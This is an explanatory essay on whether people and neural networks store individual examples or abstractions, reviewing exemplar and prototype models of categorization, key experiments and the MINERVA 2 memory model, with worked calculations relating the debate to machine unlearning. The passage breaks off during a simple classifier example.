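# Do neural networks store examples or abstractions, and what does the answer mean for unlearning?

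## What are exemplars, prototypes and rules?

Unlearning is any attempt to remove data, knowledge or behaviour from a machine-learning model after training. The method depends on what the model stored during training. Suppose a language model can explain how to make a nerve agent, and its developers want to remove this ability. If the model stores something like copies of the chemistry documents in its training data, the developers have to find and delete the dangerous ones. If it has a general understanding of chemistry, good enough to work out the answer, there may be no such copy to delete. The developers then have to remove part of that understanding while leaving the harmless chemistry intact.

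Psychologists have argued over a similar question about people since the 1960s. Someone who can recognize dogs may remember individual dogs (exemplars), a summary of them (a prototype), or a rule that separates dogs from other animals. The psychologists' definitions and mathematical models transfer fairly well to neural networks, but the notion of "storing" something transfers less well because of how networks learn.

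### One category, three kinds of memory

An exemplar is a stored record of one particular training item. Murphy (2002), in *Theories*, illustrates the exemplar view with an Irish terrier that appears in the garden. It looks extremely like some of the dogs in the observer's memory, moderately like the wolves, and slightly like a goat or a pony. The observer classifies it as a dog because its total resemblance to the remembered dogs is greatest, without using any general idea of a dog. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, allowed the records to be incomplete, since a learner who concentrates on colour may store very little about shape. They did not deny that people have general knowledge about categories, but claimed that people do not use it to judge whether something belongs to one.

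A prototype is a stored summary of a category, such as the average of its members. The term covers several kinds of summary. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, imagine four lizards with tails of 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches. A prototype made of the most common values has a 3-inch tail, and one made of averages has a 4-inch tail, though none of the lizards does. Murphy prefers a third version, a list of weighted features, in which "short hair" counts heavily towards being a dog, "long hair" counts less, and "hairless" hardly counts at all. Unlike a single ideal dog, such a list preserves some of the variety among dogs.

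A rule classifies items using only the few features needed to separate the categories. For example, barking may be enough to tell dogs from cats, without considering the size, coat or history of any particular dog. Prototypes and rules are both abstractions, meaning any stored content that summarizes many training items.

At first, researchers explained categories only by rules. Medin and Rips recount in *Concepts and Categories* that most experimenters in the middle of the last century used invented categories such as "red and striped", and took learning a category to mean discovering its definition. In the early 1970s Eleanor Rosch and her associates objected that most everyday categories have no such definition. Canaries fly, sing and build nests. Penguins have none of these characteristic features but are still birds, though people rate them as less typical. Rosch proposed that members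 of a category share a family resemblance, with many features in common among them but no single feature common to all. Prototype theories fit that picture well. Medin and Schaffer's paper raised the surprising possibility that a collection of individual records might fit it too.

### The two standard models

Both models treat an item as a point in a space, with one dimension for each feature: size, length of coat, and so on. Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, set them out side by side in a simple form. Take a new item x and two categories, A and B, with prototypes a and b. The prototype model first computes how far x lies from each prototype. For a, the distance is

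d(x, a) = Σ wₘ · |xₘ − aₘ|

where m runs over the dimensions and wₘ is the weight of dimension m. The model then turns distance into similarity,

s(x, a) = exp(−c · d(x, a))

so that similarity is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards zero with distance. Last, it turns the two similarities into the probability that a person will put x in category A:

P(A given x) = s(x, a) / (s(x, a) + s(x, b))

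The exemplar model keeps the distance and similarity formulas and drops the prototypes. It compares x with every stored member y of both categories and adds up the results:

P(A given x) = (sum of s(x, y) over the members of A) / (sum of s(x, y) over the members of A and B)

*Capturing human categorization of natural images* shows how closely prototype and exemplar strategies are related by describing both with one general formula. They differ only in whether a new item is compared with the category's average or with all its remembered members.

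The exemplar formula is a simple version of Robert Nosofsky's 1986 generalized context model, which grew out of Medin and Schaffer's context model. The context model gives each dimension on which two items differ a similarity score between 0 and 1, then multiplies the scores. The similarity of a yellow circle to a blue triangle is the similarity of the colours times the similarity of the shapes. Because the scores are multiplied, one large difference can make the overall similarity low. A mannequin resembles a human being in many respects, but its near-zero score on being alive brings the product close to zero, so people don't classify it as a person.

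Multiplication also gives more weight to a few close matches than to many loose ones. Murphy gives the example of an animal that is almost identical to two remembered dogs and unlike all the other dogs. Its total similarity to dogs is close to 2. It differs from each of 25 remembered possums on three features. Each mismatch scores 0.25, so its similarity to any one possum is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.016, and its total similarity to all 25 is only 0.39. If dogs and possums are the only candidates, the model classifies the animal as a dog about 84 per cent of the time.

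Nosofsky's generalized context model preserves this behaviour because exp(−c · d), as the exponential of a sum, splits into a product with one factor for each dimension. In the original context model, the score for a green item against a blue one combines how different the colours look with how much the learner attends to colour, and Murphy points out that the model has no way to separate them. Nosofsky's model separates them by representing how the colours look as positions in the space and the learner's attention as the weights wₘ.

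The attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so more attention to one dimension means less for the rest. A dimension with a weight of zero has no effect on the model's answers. If a single dimension has all the weight, the model still stores every exemplar, but its answers depend on only one feature, much as they would under a rule.

The sensitivity parameter c sets how fast similarity falls with distance, and therefore how sharply the model distinguishes a stored item from its neighbours. The effect is easiest to see with an item that resembles the other category. Hutchinson and colleagues reanalyse an experiment with fourteen nonsense words in two categories. Category A centres on "gafuzi" and category B on "livamo", and most members differ from their category's centre by at most one letter. The exception in category A is "livazo", which shares five of its six letters with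 the centre of category B.

With equal attention to all six letters and c set so that each mismatching letter halves the similarity, the prototype model compares "livazo" with "gafuzi" (five mismatches, similarity 1/32) and "livamo" (one mismatch, similarity 1/2). It puts "livazo" in the correct category about 6 per cent of the time. The exemplar model does so about 40 per cent of the time, because the stored copy of "livazo" contributes 1 to category A, although "livamo" and its five close variants contribute 1.75 to category B. If c is raised until each mismatch cuts similarity to a tenth, the contribution from "livamo" and its variants falls to 0.15. The exemplar model is then right about 87 per cent of the time, and the prototype model about once in ten thousand times. As long as attention stays even, no value of c raises the prototype model's accuracy on "livazo" above one half, because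 it has no record of the exception.

Lowering c has the opposite effect. When c is very small the exponential curve is nearly straight, and the summed similarity depends on little more than an item's average distance from the members of each category. The individual records are all still there, and the answers hardly show it. Goldstone and colleagues give a general warning that applies here: a claim about a mental representation means little until someone also specifies the process that uses it. (Fuller versions of the generalized context model have a further process parameter, for whether people always choose the likelier category or choose each category in proportion to its probability.)

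### Degrees of abstraction

Hampton (2003), in *Abstraction and context in concept representation*, argues that exemplar and prototype models occupy different points on one scale rather than being strict alternatives. To abstract is to keep what is relevant and discard the rest, and every model discards something. Even an exemplar in the generalized context model consists only of a position in the space and a category label. A prototype also discards the individual positions, and with them any pattern among the features. For example, if large dogs in some town tend to have short coats and small dogs long ones, the average dog is medium-sized with a medium coat, which doesn't show that size and coat length are related.

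Lee and Vanpaemel (2007), in *Exemplars, Prototypes, Similarities and Rules in Category Representation*, consider a category of four stored items in which two or more items can be merged, meaning replaced by their average. This allows fifteen possible representations. One has no merges and is the pure exemplar representation, six have one merge, seven have two, and one merges all four items into a single prototype. Where a learner falls between these extremes depends on the probability of making another merge. At 0.01 the exemplars nearly always stay separate, and at 0.99 they nearly always merge into the prototype. Researchers can then ask how much merging a learner has done instead of which of the two theories is true.

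Rules fit the scale less neatly, because how much a learner discards is partly separate from why it groups items together. By Hampton's measure, a rule such as "it barks" is very abstract, since it discards nearly everything. But Lee and Vanpaemel use a second number to separate similarity from rules, which governs whether the items that merge are the ones that resemble each other. A learner might group items that look nothing alike because they satisfy the same condition.

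### What it means for a network to store something

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training sets these weights. An algorithm repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output, and slightly adjusts all the weights to reduce that error. Once training ends, the network can run without the examples. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights and is usually shorter and on narrower data.

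A language model is a network whose basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text. Its context is the text it can draw on when it is used, such as a user's question, a pasted document and the conversation so far. Unlearning concerns the weights, but material in the context can shape an answer without changing them. A model with no trace of a fact in its weights can therefore still state the fact correctly from a document in its context.

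Hampton illustrates the scale of abstraction with a small network that takes in an item's features, passes them through a layer of hidden units, and outputs category labels. With plenty of hidden units, each training item can produce its own pattern in that layer, and the network behaves like an exemplar model. With only a few, different items have to share patterns, so the differences between them are lost and the network behaves like a prototype model. Hampton adds that too many hidden units lead to fast learning of the training items but very poor performance on new ones. This no longer holds as a general rule. Today's large networks can store a great deal of individual detail and often handle new items well, so a network's size does not determine what it stores.

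In a list, storing is a simple idea. Each dog has its own line, and erasing one line leaves the others untouched; in the exemplar formula, one term drops out of a sum. An average is already less simple. If N dogs make up a prototype, none of them has a line of its own, but the contribution of any one dog can still come out exactly, provided that somebody has kept its measurements:

new average = (N × old average − measurements of the dog) / (N − 1)

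After the subtraction, the prototype has barely changed and classifies dogs about as well as before. A network's weights contain no separate entry for each example that could be erased, and in general no term that could be subtracted. Thousands or billions of examples have adjusted the same weights, and the size and direction of each adjustment depended on the combined effect of all the earlier ones.

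Saying that a model has stored an item can mean at least three things. It can mean reproduction, where some input makes the model output the item. It can mean influence, where the weights differ from what they would have been without the item in the training data. Or it can mean location, where an identifiable part of the network holds the item and little else, so that removing that part would remove the item and leave the rest intact.

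A training item can influence a network without being reproducible or having its own location in the weights. Similarly, when many dogs are averaged into a prototype, each dog affects the average but is not stored separately within it. Almost every training item changes a network's weights at least slightly, yet the network may be unable to reproduce most of those items. A network may also recite a passage word for word without storing it in a separate region, because the weights that produce the passage also produce much else. And a model can output a sentence that was never in its training data if the sentence is predictable enough, so even exact reproduction is imperfect evidence that a particular item influenced the model.

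The terms "memorization" and "generalization" depend on these distinctions. Memorization is retaining information specific to particular training items, beyond what the model would have learned from the rest of the data. Generalization is performing well on items that were not in the training data.

What a developer has to undo depends on the harm. If a model might recite a private letter, the main worry is reproduction. If a person withdraws consent to the use of their data, the main worry is the data's influence on the model, even if the model can't recite any of it. The ability to help someone make a nerve agent is a harder case. If it comes from a few documents containing the recipe, the problem is similar to that of the letter. If it comes from an abstraction supported by thousands of ordinary chemistry texts, removing any one of them barely changes the abstraction.

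## How did psychologists test which of them people store?

Psychologists cannot directly see whether a person's memory holds individual dogs or an average dog, so they teach people an unfamiliar category and infer what those people stored from which new items they classify well, what mistakes they make and what they forget. In a classification test, people decide which category an item belongs to, and in a recognition test, they decide whether they have seen that exact item before.

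### Dot patterns

Michael Posner and Steven Keele popularized the best-known task of this kind in 1968. The experimenter creates a prototype by placing nine dots at random on an invisible 30-by-30 grid, then creates distortions of it by moving each dot a short way in a random direction. People learn to sort distortions of several prototypes into categories without seeing the prototypes themselves. They then classify a mixture of old distortions, new distortions and the prototypes, either immediately or some days later.

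Medin and Schaffer report that Posner and Keele, Donald Homa and others regularly found that people classified the unseen prototype about as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had studied. People did better on the studied patterns than on other new ones, and their accuracy on new patterns fell with distance from the prototype. After several days, their performance had dropped more on the studied patterns than on the prototype or the other new patterns.

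Psychologists usually explained these results by saying that people store both records of individual patterns and an abstracted prototype. The records would explain why people did better on patterns they had studied, and the prototype would explain why accuracy depended on distance from the centre. If the records fade faster than the prototype, that would also explain the effect of delay.

Medin and Schaffer argued that the individual records alone could explain all of this. A prototype lies in the middle of its category, so it usually has more close neighbours among the studied patterns than any other item, and it is unlikely to resemble anything in a rival category. Its total similarity to the stored records is therefore high, even though nobody has stored the prototype itself.

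Medin and Schaffer explain forgetting as a loss of distinctiveness. Features that differ come to seem more alike, so their similarity scores rise. In a small example with three items per category, every mismatching feature starts with a score of 0.1, and the model classifies one studied item and one new item correctly about 90 per cent of the time. When the score rises to 0.4, accuracy drops to about 65 per cent on the studied item and 69 per cent on the new one. Accuracy on the studied item had come mostly from its exact match with its own record, which counts for less once the other records look similar too. Accuracy on the new item falls less because it never had an exact match.

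Medin and Schaffer also found the effect of delay in their own first experiment, which used cards with geometric shapes. On a six-point scale that combined correctness with confidence, scores for studied cards fell from 5.3 to 4.4 over a week, while scores for new cards fell from 3.9 to 3.8. Scores for some new cards had little room to fall because they started close to 3.5, the score for guessing. But when Medin and Schaffer counted only the new cards that people had classified clearly better than chance, scores for those cards kept 64 per cent of their initial advantage over guessing, compared with 41 per cent for studied cards.

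The dot patterns therefore don't settle the question. Later simulations of memories that contain only exemplars have also produced prototype effects, and nearly every model predicts that people will do well on a prototype. To test the models against each other, researchers needed categories for which the models' predictions differ.

### Categories on which the models disagree

Medin and Schaffer built the most influential of these, a set of five items in category A and four in category B. The items were cards showing shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number. In the table, 1 is the value more common in category A (red, for example) and 0 is the other value. The last column gives the average number of errors people made on each card while learning.

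| Category | Colour | Form | Size | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.9 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.8 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |

The critical comparison is between the top two cards, 1110 and 1010. They differ only in form, where 1110 has the value typical of category A. The prototype of category A is 1111, so 1010 is never closer to it than 1110 is, whatever the attention weights. A prototype model therefore predicts that 1110 will be at least as easy to learn as 1010.

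The exemplar model usually predicts the reverse, that people will classify card 1010 more accurately than card 1110. Card 1010 differs by one feature from two other members of category A and from no member of category B. Card 1110 differs by one feature from only one other member of A and from two members of B. If each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.3, the model predicts that people will classify 1010 correctly 85 per cent of the time and 1110 correctly 71 per cent of the time.

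Thirty-two people went through the nine cards up to sixteen times, and they made more errors on 1110, as the exemplar model predicted. A later test without feedback showed a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to be statistically reliable. Nobody recognized 1111 as new, although they had never seen it. This is only weak evidence for prototypes, because people wrongly accepted 87 per cent of all the new cards as old.

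Many later experiments reused the set. Smith and Minda's *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000) reanalysed thirty of its uses, from eight articles over twenty years, and concluded that they do not clearly support exemplar theory. The set has so few items, and its categories are so poorly separated, that memorizing the cards may be the easiest strategy. Even so, only 19 of Medin and Schaffer's 32 participants ever got through all nine cards without an error. The exemplar models fitted the thirty results better only because they captured people's advantage on items they had studied. Other models fitted equally well once they could capture that advantage too. One such model would combine a prototype with a little memory for particular items.

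The criticism seems fair, but it only narrows the original finding. People can apparently classify by remembering individual examples when a category has little to summarize. Testing whether they do the same with larger, more coherent categories requires a different experiment.

### Early and late in learning

Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, had already run one. They suspected that the standard experiments also favoured exemplars by fitting the models only after long training, when people had seen the same few items many times. So they followed learning from the start, with seven nonsense words in each category. One version had the same structure as the "gafuzi" and "livamo" categories, including an exception in each, and another had no exceptions.

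Smith and Minda divided the training into stretches of 56 trials and fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each person's answers in each stretch. They measured misfit by adding up the squared differences between the predicted and observed proportions for the fourteen words, so lower numbers are better. In their second experiment, which had 560 trials, the early misfit for the categories with exceptions was 0.47 for the prototype model and 0.56 for the exemplar model. By the end, it was 0.65 for the prototype model and 0.30 for the exemplar model. The exemplar model also fit better by the end for the categories without exceptions (0.20 versus 0.43), but the prototype model's early advantage on those categories, which had appeared in the first experiment, was not reliable. With smaller and less distinct categories, the exemplar model fit better from the beginning.

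To find out how large the prototype model's early advantage could be, Smith and Minda simulated 500 learners who used only prototypes and 500 who used only exemplars, and fitted both models to all of them. The prototype model's advantage was 0.07 on the simulated prototype users and had averaged 0.065 early in training for the people in the first experiment, about what one would expect if they had all relied on prototypes. Even the best simple rule, using one or two letters, had about twice the prototype model's misfit, or more.

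Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that Smith and Minda had confused what people store with how they turn it into an answer. The basic exemplar formula leaves no room for differences in how people choose. If S_A and S_B are an item's summed similarities to the members of the two categories, a more flexible version is

P(A given x) = S_A^γ / (S_A^γ + S_B^γ)

When γ = 1, this is the basic model. Larger values mean that people choose the more likely category more consistently. If 70 per cent of an item's similarity is to category A, the model predicts that people will answer A 70 per cent of the time when γ is 1 and about 93 per cent when γ is 3. With this addition, Nosofsky and Zaki's exemplar model accounted for Smith and Minda's results.

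Nosofsky and Zaki also objected that Smith and Minda had fitted the models only to answers on the training words, which does not test how people generalize. When they included new items, the exemplar model predicted people's answers better. *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* (2002) also tracked how individuals classified new items as they learned, and found that people differed in how they generalized.

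Smith and Minda established that people's answers change during training. Early on, the answers look more like those of someone using a prototype than the basic exemplar model allows. Concluding that people store a prototype first and individual words later also requires ruling out a change in how they choose their answers.

### Classifying without recognizing

Amnesia seemed to offer a more direct test. If people classify new items by consulting their memories of old ones, patients who can no longer form such memories should be bad at classification.

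Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire tested this in 1993 with amnesic patients and people with normal memory. They showed both groups forty distortions of a single dot pattern and asked them only to point to the centre dot of each. Afterwards they told them that all the patterns had belonged to one category, and asked which of a series of new patterns also belonged to it. The patients did about as well as the others, at roughly 60 per cent correct. On a recognition test with five patterns, each shown eight times, people with normal memory scored about 80 per cent and the patients did significantly worse. Later, a profoundly amnesic man known as E.P. classified patterns almost normally but recognized them no better than chance.

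Knowlton and Squire concluded that classification does not depend on memory for individual items, and that a separate kind of memory, which works without conscious recollection, can learn a category. Nosofsky and Zaki (1998), in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, showed that a single store of exemplars could produce the same pattern. They assumed that the patients stored the same kind of records as everyone else but had a lower sensitivity c, which made similar items harder to tell apart. To check this, they tested people with normal memory after various delays, which should also lower sensitivity. The results closely matched those of Knowlton and Squire's participants.

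The explanation works because the two tests used different materials. The forty patterns for classification all resembled one another, so a new member of the category was close to many records, while an unrelated pattern was close to none. Even a person with blurred memories can tell these apart. The five patterns for recognition were unlike one another, so an old pattern stood out mainly because it matched its own record, and blurring removes much of that advantage.

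E.P. is harder to explain this way, because his recognition was at chance. Palmeri and Flanery (1999), in *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training*, questioned whether he had needed to remember anything from training. They told people with normal memory that patterns had just been flashed too briefly to notice, when none had been shown. On the usual tests, the participants' recognition was at chance, as it had to be, but they classified quite well. They had learned the category from the test itself, since it contained dozens of patterns, many of them alike. E.P. might have done the same by keeping the last few patterns in mind, which some amnesic patients can do.

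By 2008, defenders of the original reading had a partial answer. Andrea Bozoki, Murray Grossman and Edward Smith had tested people with mild Alzheimer's disease on categories of cartoon animals, after training only some of the patients. The untrained patients showed how much could be learned from the test alone. The trained patients did better, and their gain from training was indistinguishable from that of healthy people of the same age. The result seems strong for cartoon animals. With dot patterns, however, Palmeri and Flanery had found that training gave healthy people no benefit over the test alone, and nobody had yet compared trained and untrained patients on those patterns.

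The defenders conceded that Nosofsky and Zaki were right about the mismatched materials, and turned to brain scans that avoided the problem. In 2003 Paul Reber and colleagues had given two groups the same dot patterns but told only one group in advance that there was a category to learn. When the informed group later classified patterns, those in the category produced more activity than those outside it in the hippocampus, a region important for conscious memory. In the other group, the clearest difference was reduced activity in a visual area, as happens when people see something for a second time. A single memory system would not obviously produce these different results. But a later study found hippocampal activity in people who had not been told about the category, so the groups may differ only in degree.

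If amnesic patients do have a second way to learn categories, it need not contain a stored average, or prototype. On the defenders' account, seeing many similar patterns makes the brain faster at processing the features they share. A new pattern with many of those features is easy to process, and the person takes this ease as a sign that it belongs to the category. The result is still an abstraction, but it is a change in perception rather than something the person could retrieve and compare with new patterns.

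### Looking for both in the brain

Other researchers used brain scans to look for prototypes and exemplars directly. For each test item, they calculated its similarity to the prototypes and, separately, to the stored exemplars. They looked for brain regions whose activity rose and fell with one of these numbers. Early results conflicted. Michael Mack and colleagues reported in 2013 that activity in several regions followed the exemplar model and that no region's activity followed the prototype model. In 2018, Caitlin Bowman and Dagmar Zeithamova found activity that followed the prototype model, including in the hippocampus. But the two experiments used different tasks.

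*Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova, 2020) therefore used a single task designed to encourage both. Twenty-nine people learned two species of cartoon animal, Febbles and Badoons, that varied in eight features. Every training animal differed from its species' prototype in two features, which kept the prototype easy to extract. To encourage memory for individual animals, participants watched them appear with their names instead of guessing and receiving feedback. They took four short tests during learning and a longer one at the end.

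During learning, people classified about 83 per cent of the training animals correctly, and 77 per cent of new animals that were equally far from the prototype. A pure prototype model predicts equal accuracy on the two. Accuracy also fell with distance from the prototype, as in the dot-pattern experiments. In the scans from this phase, the prototype model matched activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus, and the exemplar model matched activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex.

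By the final test, only the prototype activity remained, and the training animals no longer had a statistically reliable advantage. The prototype model then fitted the answers of 66 per cent of participants better than the other model did. In the first half of learning, the two models had fitted about equally well for 66 per cent of participants.

Smith and Minda found almost the opposite, that people relied on exemplars in the end. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Smith and Minda drilled people on fourteen words with feedback, and one version included exceptions that people could classify only by remembering the individual words. Bowman and colleagues' animals included no exceptions, so someone who remembered only the two prototypes could still classify every animal correctly. People may not form the two kinds of memory in a fixed order.

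An animal that resembles the stored Febbles usually resembles the Febble prototype too, so the two models' predictions for the scans overlap. Activity that follows the prototype model shows that a brain region responds to something like closeness to the centre of a category, but not that the region contains a prototype.

### Where the debate stands

Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, argue that the pure exemplar view has failed, and that people and other animals use exemplars, prototypes and rules. Much of their evidence comes from animals. In one experiment, macaques learned families of shapes made by distorting prototypes, and accepted the prototypes as members almost every time. Smith and colleagues argue that an animal relying on stored exemplars should be less certain, because the exemplars are scattered around the centre of the category and even the prototype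 can't be close to all of them. The exemplar model's predictions were often wrong by about ten percentage points, and attempts to improve its fit failed.

The monkeys had trouble learning the exceptions. One macaque had about 15,000 attempts at four exceptional shapes, plus thousands of correction trials, and still put them in the category they resembled. Two of the three monkeys eventually learned the exceptions. In a similar task with coloured patterns, pigeons and humans also misclassified the exceptions at first, consistent with a prototype model, but an exemplar model fit their later answers better. Smith and colleagues give more weight to the early answers because wild monkeys don't get thousands of chances to learn which birds are eagles.

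Defenders of exemplar models answer some of this evidence by arguing that learning during the test can help produce the sharp rise in acceptance near the prototype that people show with dot patterns. They can also point to natural categories. In *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar taught people to classify types of rock. They compared the two models' predictions in a space with many dimensions, based partly on people's ratings of the rocks' features. The exemplar model accounted better for people's classifications, even though the large categories and delayed tests should both have favoured prototypes.

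The results with rocks are strong evidence against the idea that exemplar models succeed only with a handful of artificial cards. They are weaker support for the claim that people use only exemplars, since anyone who makes that claim also has to explain the early mistakes on exceptions. Bowman and colleagues' suggestion that people can hold both kinds of memory at once fits more of the evidence, but it is also harder to refute. A model with both can explain good performance on prototypes as well as good memory for exceptions, unless it specifies in advance when people will rely on each.

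## Can behaviour alone show what is stored?

Psychologists infer what people store from how they classify things, but this inference can be unreliable. A memory that holds only individual examples can produce an average when someone consults it, so it may behave the same as one that had already worked out the average and discarded the examples. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, demonstrated this with a computer model of memory called MINERVA 2.

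### An average that no one stored

MINERVA 2 records every experience as a separate trace, even when the same thing happens twice. A trace is a list of features, each with the value +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means that the feature is unknown. In most of Hintzman's simulations, a trace has 23 features, of which the first ten encode the name of a category and the other thirteen describe a pattern. The experimenter consults the memory by presenting a probe, a list of the same kind that may be incomplete. A probe with only a category name, for example, has zeros for the last thirteen features.

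The model compares the probe P with every trace T at once. It multiplies the two lists feature by feature, adds up the products, and divides by N, the number of features on which at least one of the lists has a value other than 0:

S = Σ P(j) · T(j) / N

The similarity S is 1 for identical lists, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. The trace's activation is the cube of its similarity, which makes close matches count for far more than loose ones. A trace with a similarity of .8 has an activation of .512, and one with a similarity of .2 has an activation of .008, so it takes 64 of the loose matches to equal the close one, instead of the four it would take without the cube.

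The memory returns an "echo" that combines all the traces. For each feature, the model multiplies the value in each trace by that trace's activation, then adds the products. Suppose four traces carry the name of category A and the patterns 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111, with each 0 standing for −1. A probe containing only the name activates all four equally. On every feature, three traces have +1 and one has −1, so every sum is positive. The echo therefore has the pattern 1111, the category's prototype, although no trace contains it.

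Hintzman ran the same test with categories of three, six and nine patterns, making each pattern by reversing four of a prototype's thirteen features. In a typical run, the name of the largest category produced an echo with the wrong sign on only one feature, so the echo was closer to the prototype than any stored pattern. Across twenty simulated learners, the average correlation between echo and prototype was .62 for the categories of three and .79 for the categories of nine.

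An earlier version of the model, Hintzman and Ludlam's 1980 simulation, had already dealt with forgetting. It stored only exemplars and put each test item in the category of the stored item that matched it best. As the traces lost features at random, classification accuracy fell more for the old items than for the prototype, which had never been stored. MINERVA 2 reproduced this pattern, which is also found in people. Like Medin and Schaffer, Hintzman attributes it to the old item's reliance on one perfect match. The prototype has several fairly good matches, which help more once most of the features are gone.

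Hintzman tried to reproduce the general shape of the human results, not to fit them exactly. His first simulated learners forgot faster than people do, but storing six copies of each item instead of one brought them closer. He also did not claim that people never store abstractions. In his theory, someone who calls up an echo and reflects on it stores that thought as another trace.

A memory of this kind can also find similarities of meaning in ordinary text. Jones, in *When does abstraction occur in semantic memory*, describes Peter Kwantes's 2005 model, which is based on MINERVA 2. For each word, the model stores only a record of the documents it appeared in. Even if two synonyms never appear in the same document, they activate many of the same other words, so their echoes are very similar. An older method, latent semantic analysis, finds such similarities by compressing the same records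 to about 300 dimensions during learning. Kwantes's model keeps the full records and does the equivalent work when someone asks about a word.

### A store and a way of using it

In a 1990 chapter on the "indistinguishability" of exemplar memory and abstraction, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou developed cases like these into a general argument. A representation yields predictions only when combined with a process that uses it, so every experiment tests the two together. If exemplars give the wrong predictions with one process, they may give the right ones with another. With a suitable process, an abstraction that retains enough information can also make the same predictions as an exemplar model.

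One of Hintzman's simulations shows how much the retrieval process can matter. In 1981 Renée Elio and John Anderson taught people descriptions of the members of two fictional clubs. People classified a new person more accurately when the members whom that person resembled also resembled one another, even though the new person was no more similar to each of them. Elio and Anderson concluded that people had stored a generalization about the club. MINERVA 2 at first seemed to support this conclusion, because with a single echo it classified the two kinds of item about equally well (71 and 68 per cent correct, not a reliable difference). Hintzman then fed the echo back into the memory as a new probe, and repeated this with the next echo. Accuracy was now 72 per cent when the stored items resembled one another and 57 per cent when they did not. The difference arose mainly because the model got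 worse at the second kind of item, but it was in the same direction as in people, and the stored traces had not changed.

The argument also applies to changes over time. *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* reports that people first generalized from single features and later from overall similarity. The paper calls the interpretation of this change, which looks like a switch from rules to exemplars, "a far thornier issue" than the change itself.

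Barsalou's argument has limits, because no process can recover information that the store has discarded. A memory containing only two averages cannot reliably classify an exception like "livazo", however it uses them. Correct answers on exceptions therefore show that something specific to those items has survived. Wrong answers are less informative, since the process may fail to retrieve information that is still stored. Likewise, after unlearning, a model that no longer answers a question may have lost the knowledge itself or only one way of retrieving it.

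Behaviour can also force a theory to become more complex. In experiments by Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben, people who had read about secretaries on a morning break rated coffee the most typical beverage, then tea, then milk. After a story about a truck driver having a doughnut at a truck stop, milk moved ahead of tea. A single stored prototype of a beverage can't easily produce both orders. MINERVA 2 produced a similar reversal in a simulation where each trace included features of its setting. A prototype theory could explain the reversal by assuming that people store a separate prototype for each setting, but each added prototype makes it more like a theory in which people store exemplars.

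### Removing one example

An experimenter can learn more from behaviour if they can also change what is stored. Category A in the MINERVA example has the cards 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111. Suppose category B has the cards 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000, and each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.3.

In the exemplar model, the unseen card 1111 differs by one feature from each card in A and by three from each card in B. Its total similarity is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to A and 4 × 0.027 = 0.108 to B, so the model puts it in A with a probability of 1.2 / 1.308, or about .92. The stored card 1110 has a similarity of 1 to its own record and 0.09 to each of the other three cards in A, a total of 1.27. Its similarity is 0.09 to each of three cards in B and 0.008 to the fourth, a total of 0.278. The model therefore puts the stored card in A with a probability of about .82, which is lower than the probability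 for the unseen card.

The prototype model compares each card with the category averages, which are 0.75 on every feature for A and 0.25 on every feature for B. Summing the differences gives 1110 a distance of 1.5 from A and 2.5 from B. If each unit of distance multiplies similarity by 0.3, the model puts 1110 in A with a probability of about .77. For 1111 the probability is .92, the same as in the exemplar model, and the two models' predictions also match for every other unseen card.

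An experimenter who saw only the answers would have trouble telling these models apart. If similarity in the prototype model falls a little faster, to a quarter of its value with each unit of distance, its predictions are within two and a half percentage points of the exemplar model's on all sixteen possible cards. On the studied cards, the models then predict 80 and 82 per cent correct answers, and the experimenter would need roughly 1,500 answers to distinguish that difference from chance.

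We now delete 1110 from both models, keeping the original value of 0.3. In the prototype model, we do this by recalculating the average of A from the remaining three cards.

| Probability of category A | 1111, before | 1111, after | 1110, before | 1110, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar model | .92 | .89 | .82 | .49 |
| Prototype model | .92 | .92 | .77 | .65 |

Without its own record, 1110 is as similar to the three remaining cards in A as to three of the cards in B. The fourth card in B adds only a little similarity, so the exemplar model is nearly guessing, with a slight lean towards B. The prototype model still puts the card in A, because 1110 is 2 units from the new average of A and 2.5 from the average of B. The gap between the models' predictions for 1110 has grown from 5 percentage points to 15.

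A developer can train one copy of a neural network with an item and another without it, then compare their answers. Psychologists can't remove a memory from a person this way, but they can add one. Hampton describes a 1991 study in which Lee Brooks and colleagues had doctors look through labelled slides of skin diseases and later diagnose new slides. Despite their training in general rules, the doctors consistently shifted their diagnoses towards diseases they had recently seen in similar-looking slides.

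### One predictor, two formulas

Deletion shows how strongly an answer depends on an item, but not the form in which the model stores that item. We can see this in a very simple classifier with one weight for each of the four features. We write each 0 on the eight cards as −1, then train the classifier by adding up the cards in A and subtracting the cards in B, which gives the weights (4, 4, 4, 4). To classify a card, the classifier multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. A positive score means A. Card 1110 scores 4 + 4 + 4 − 4 = 8.

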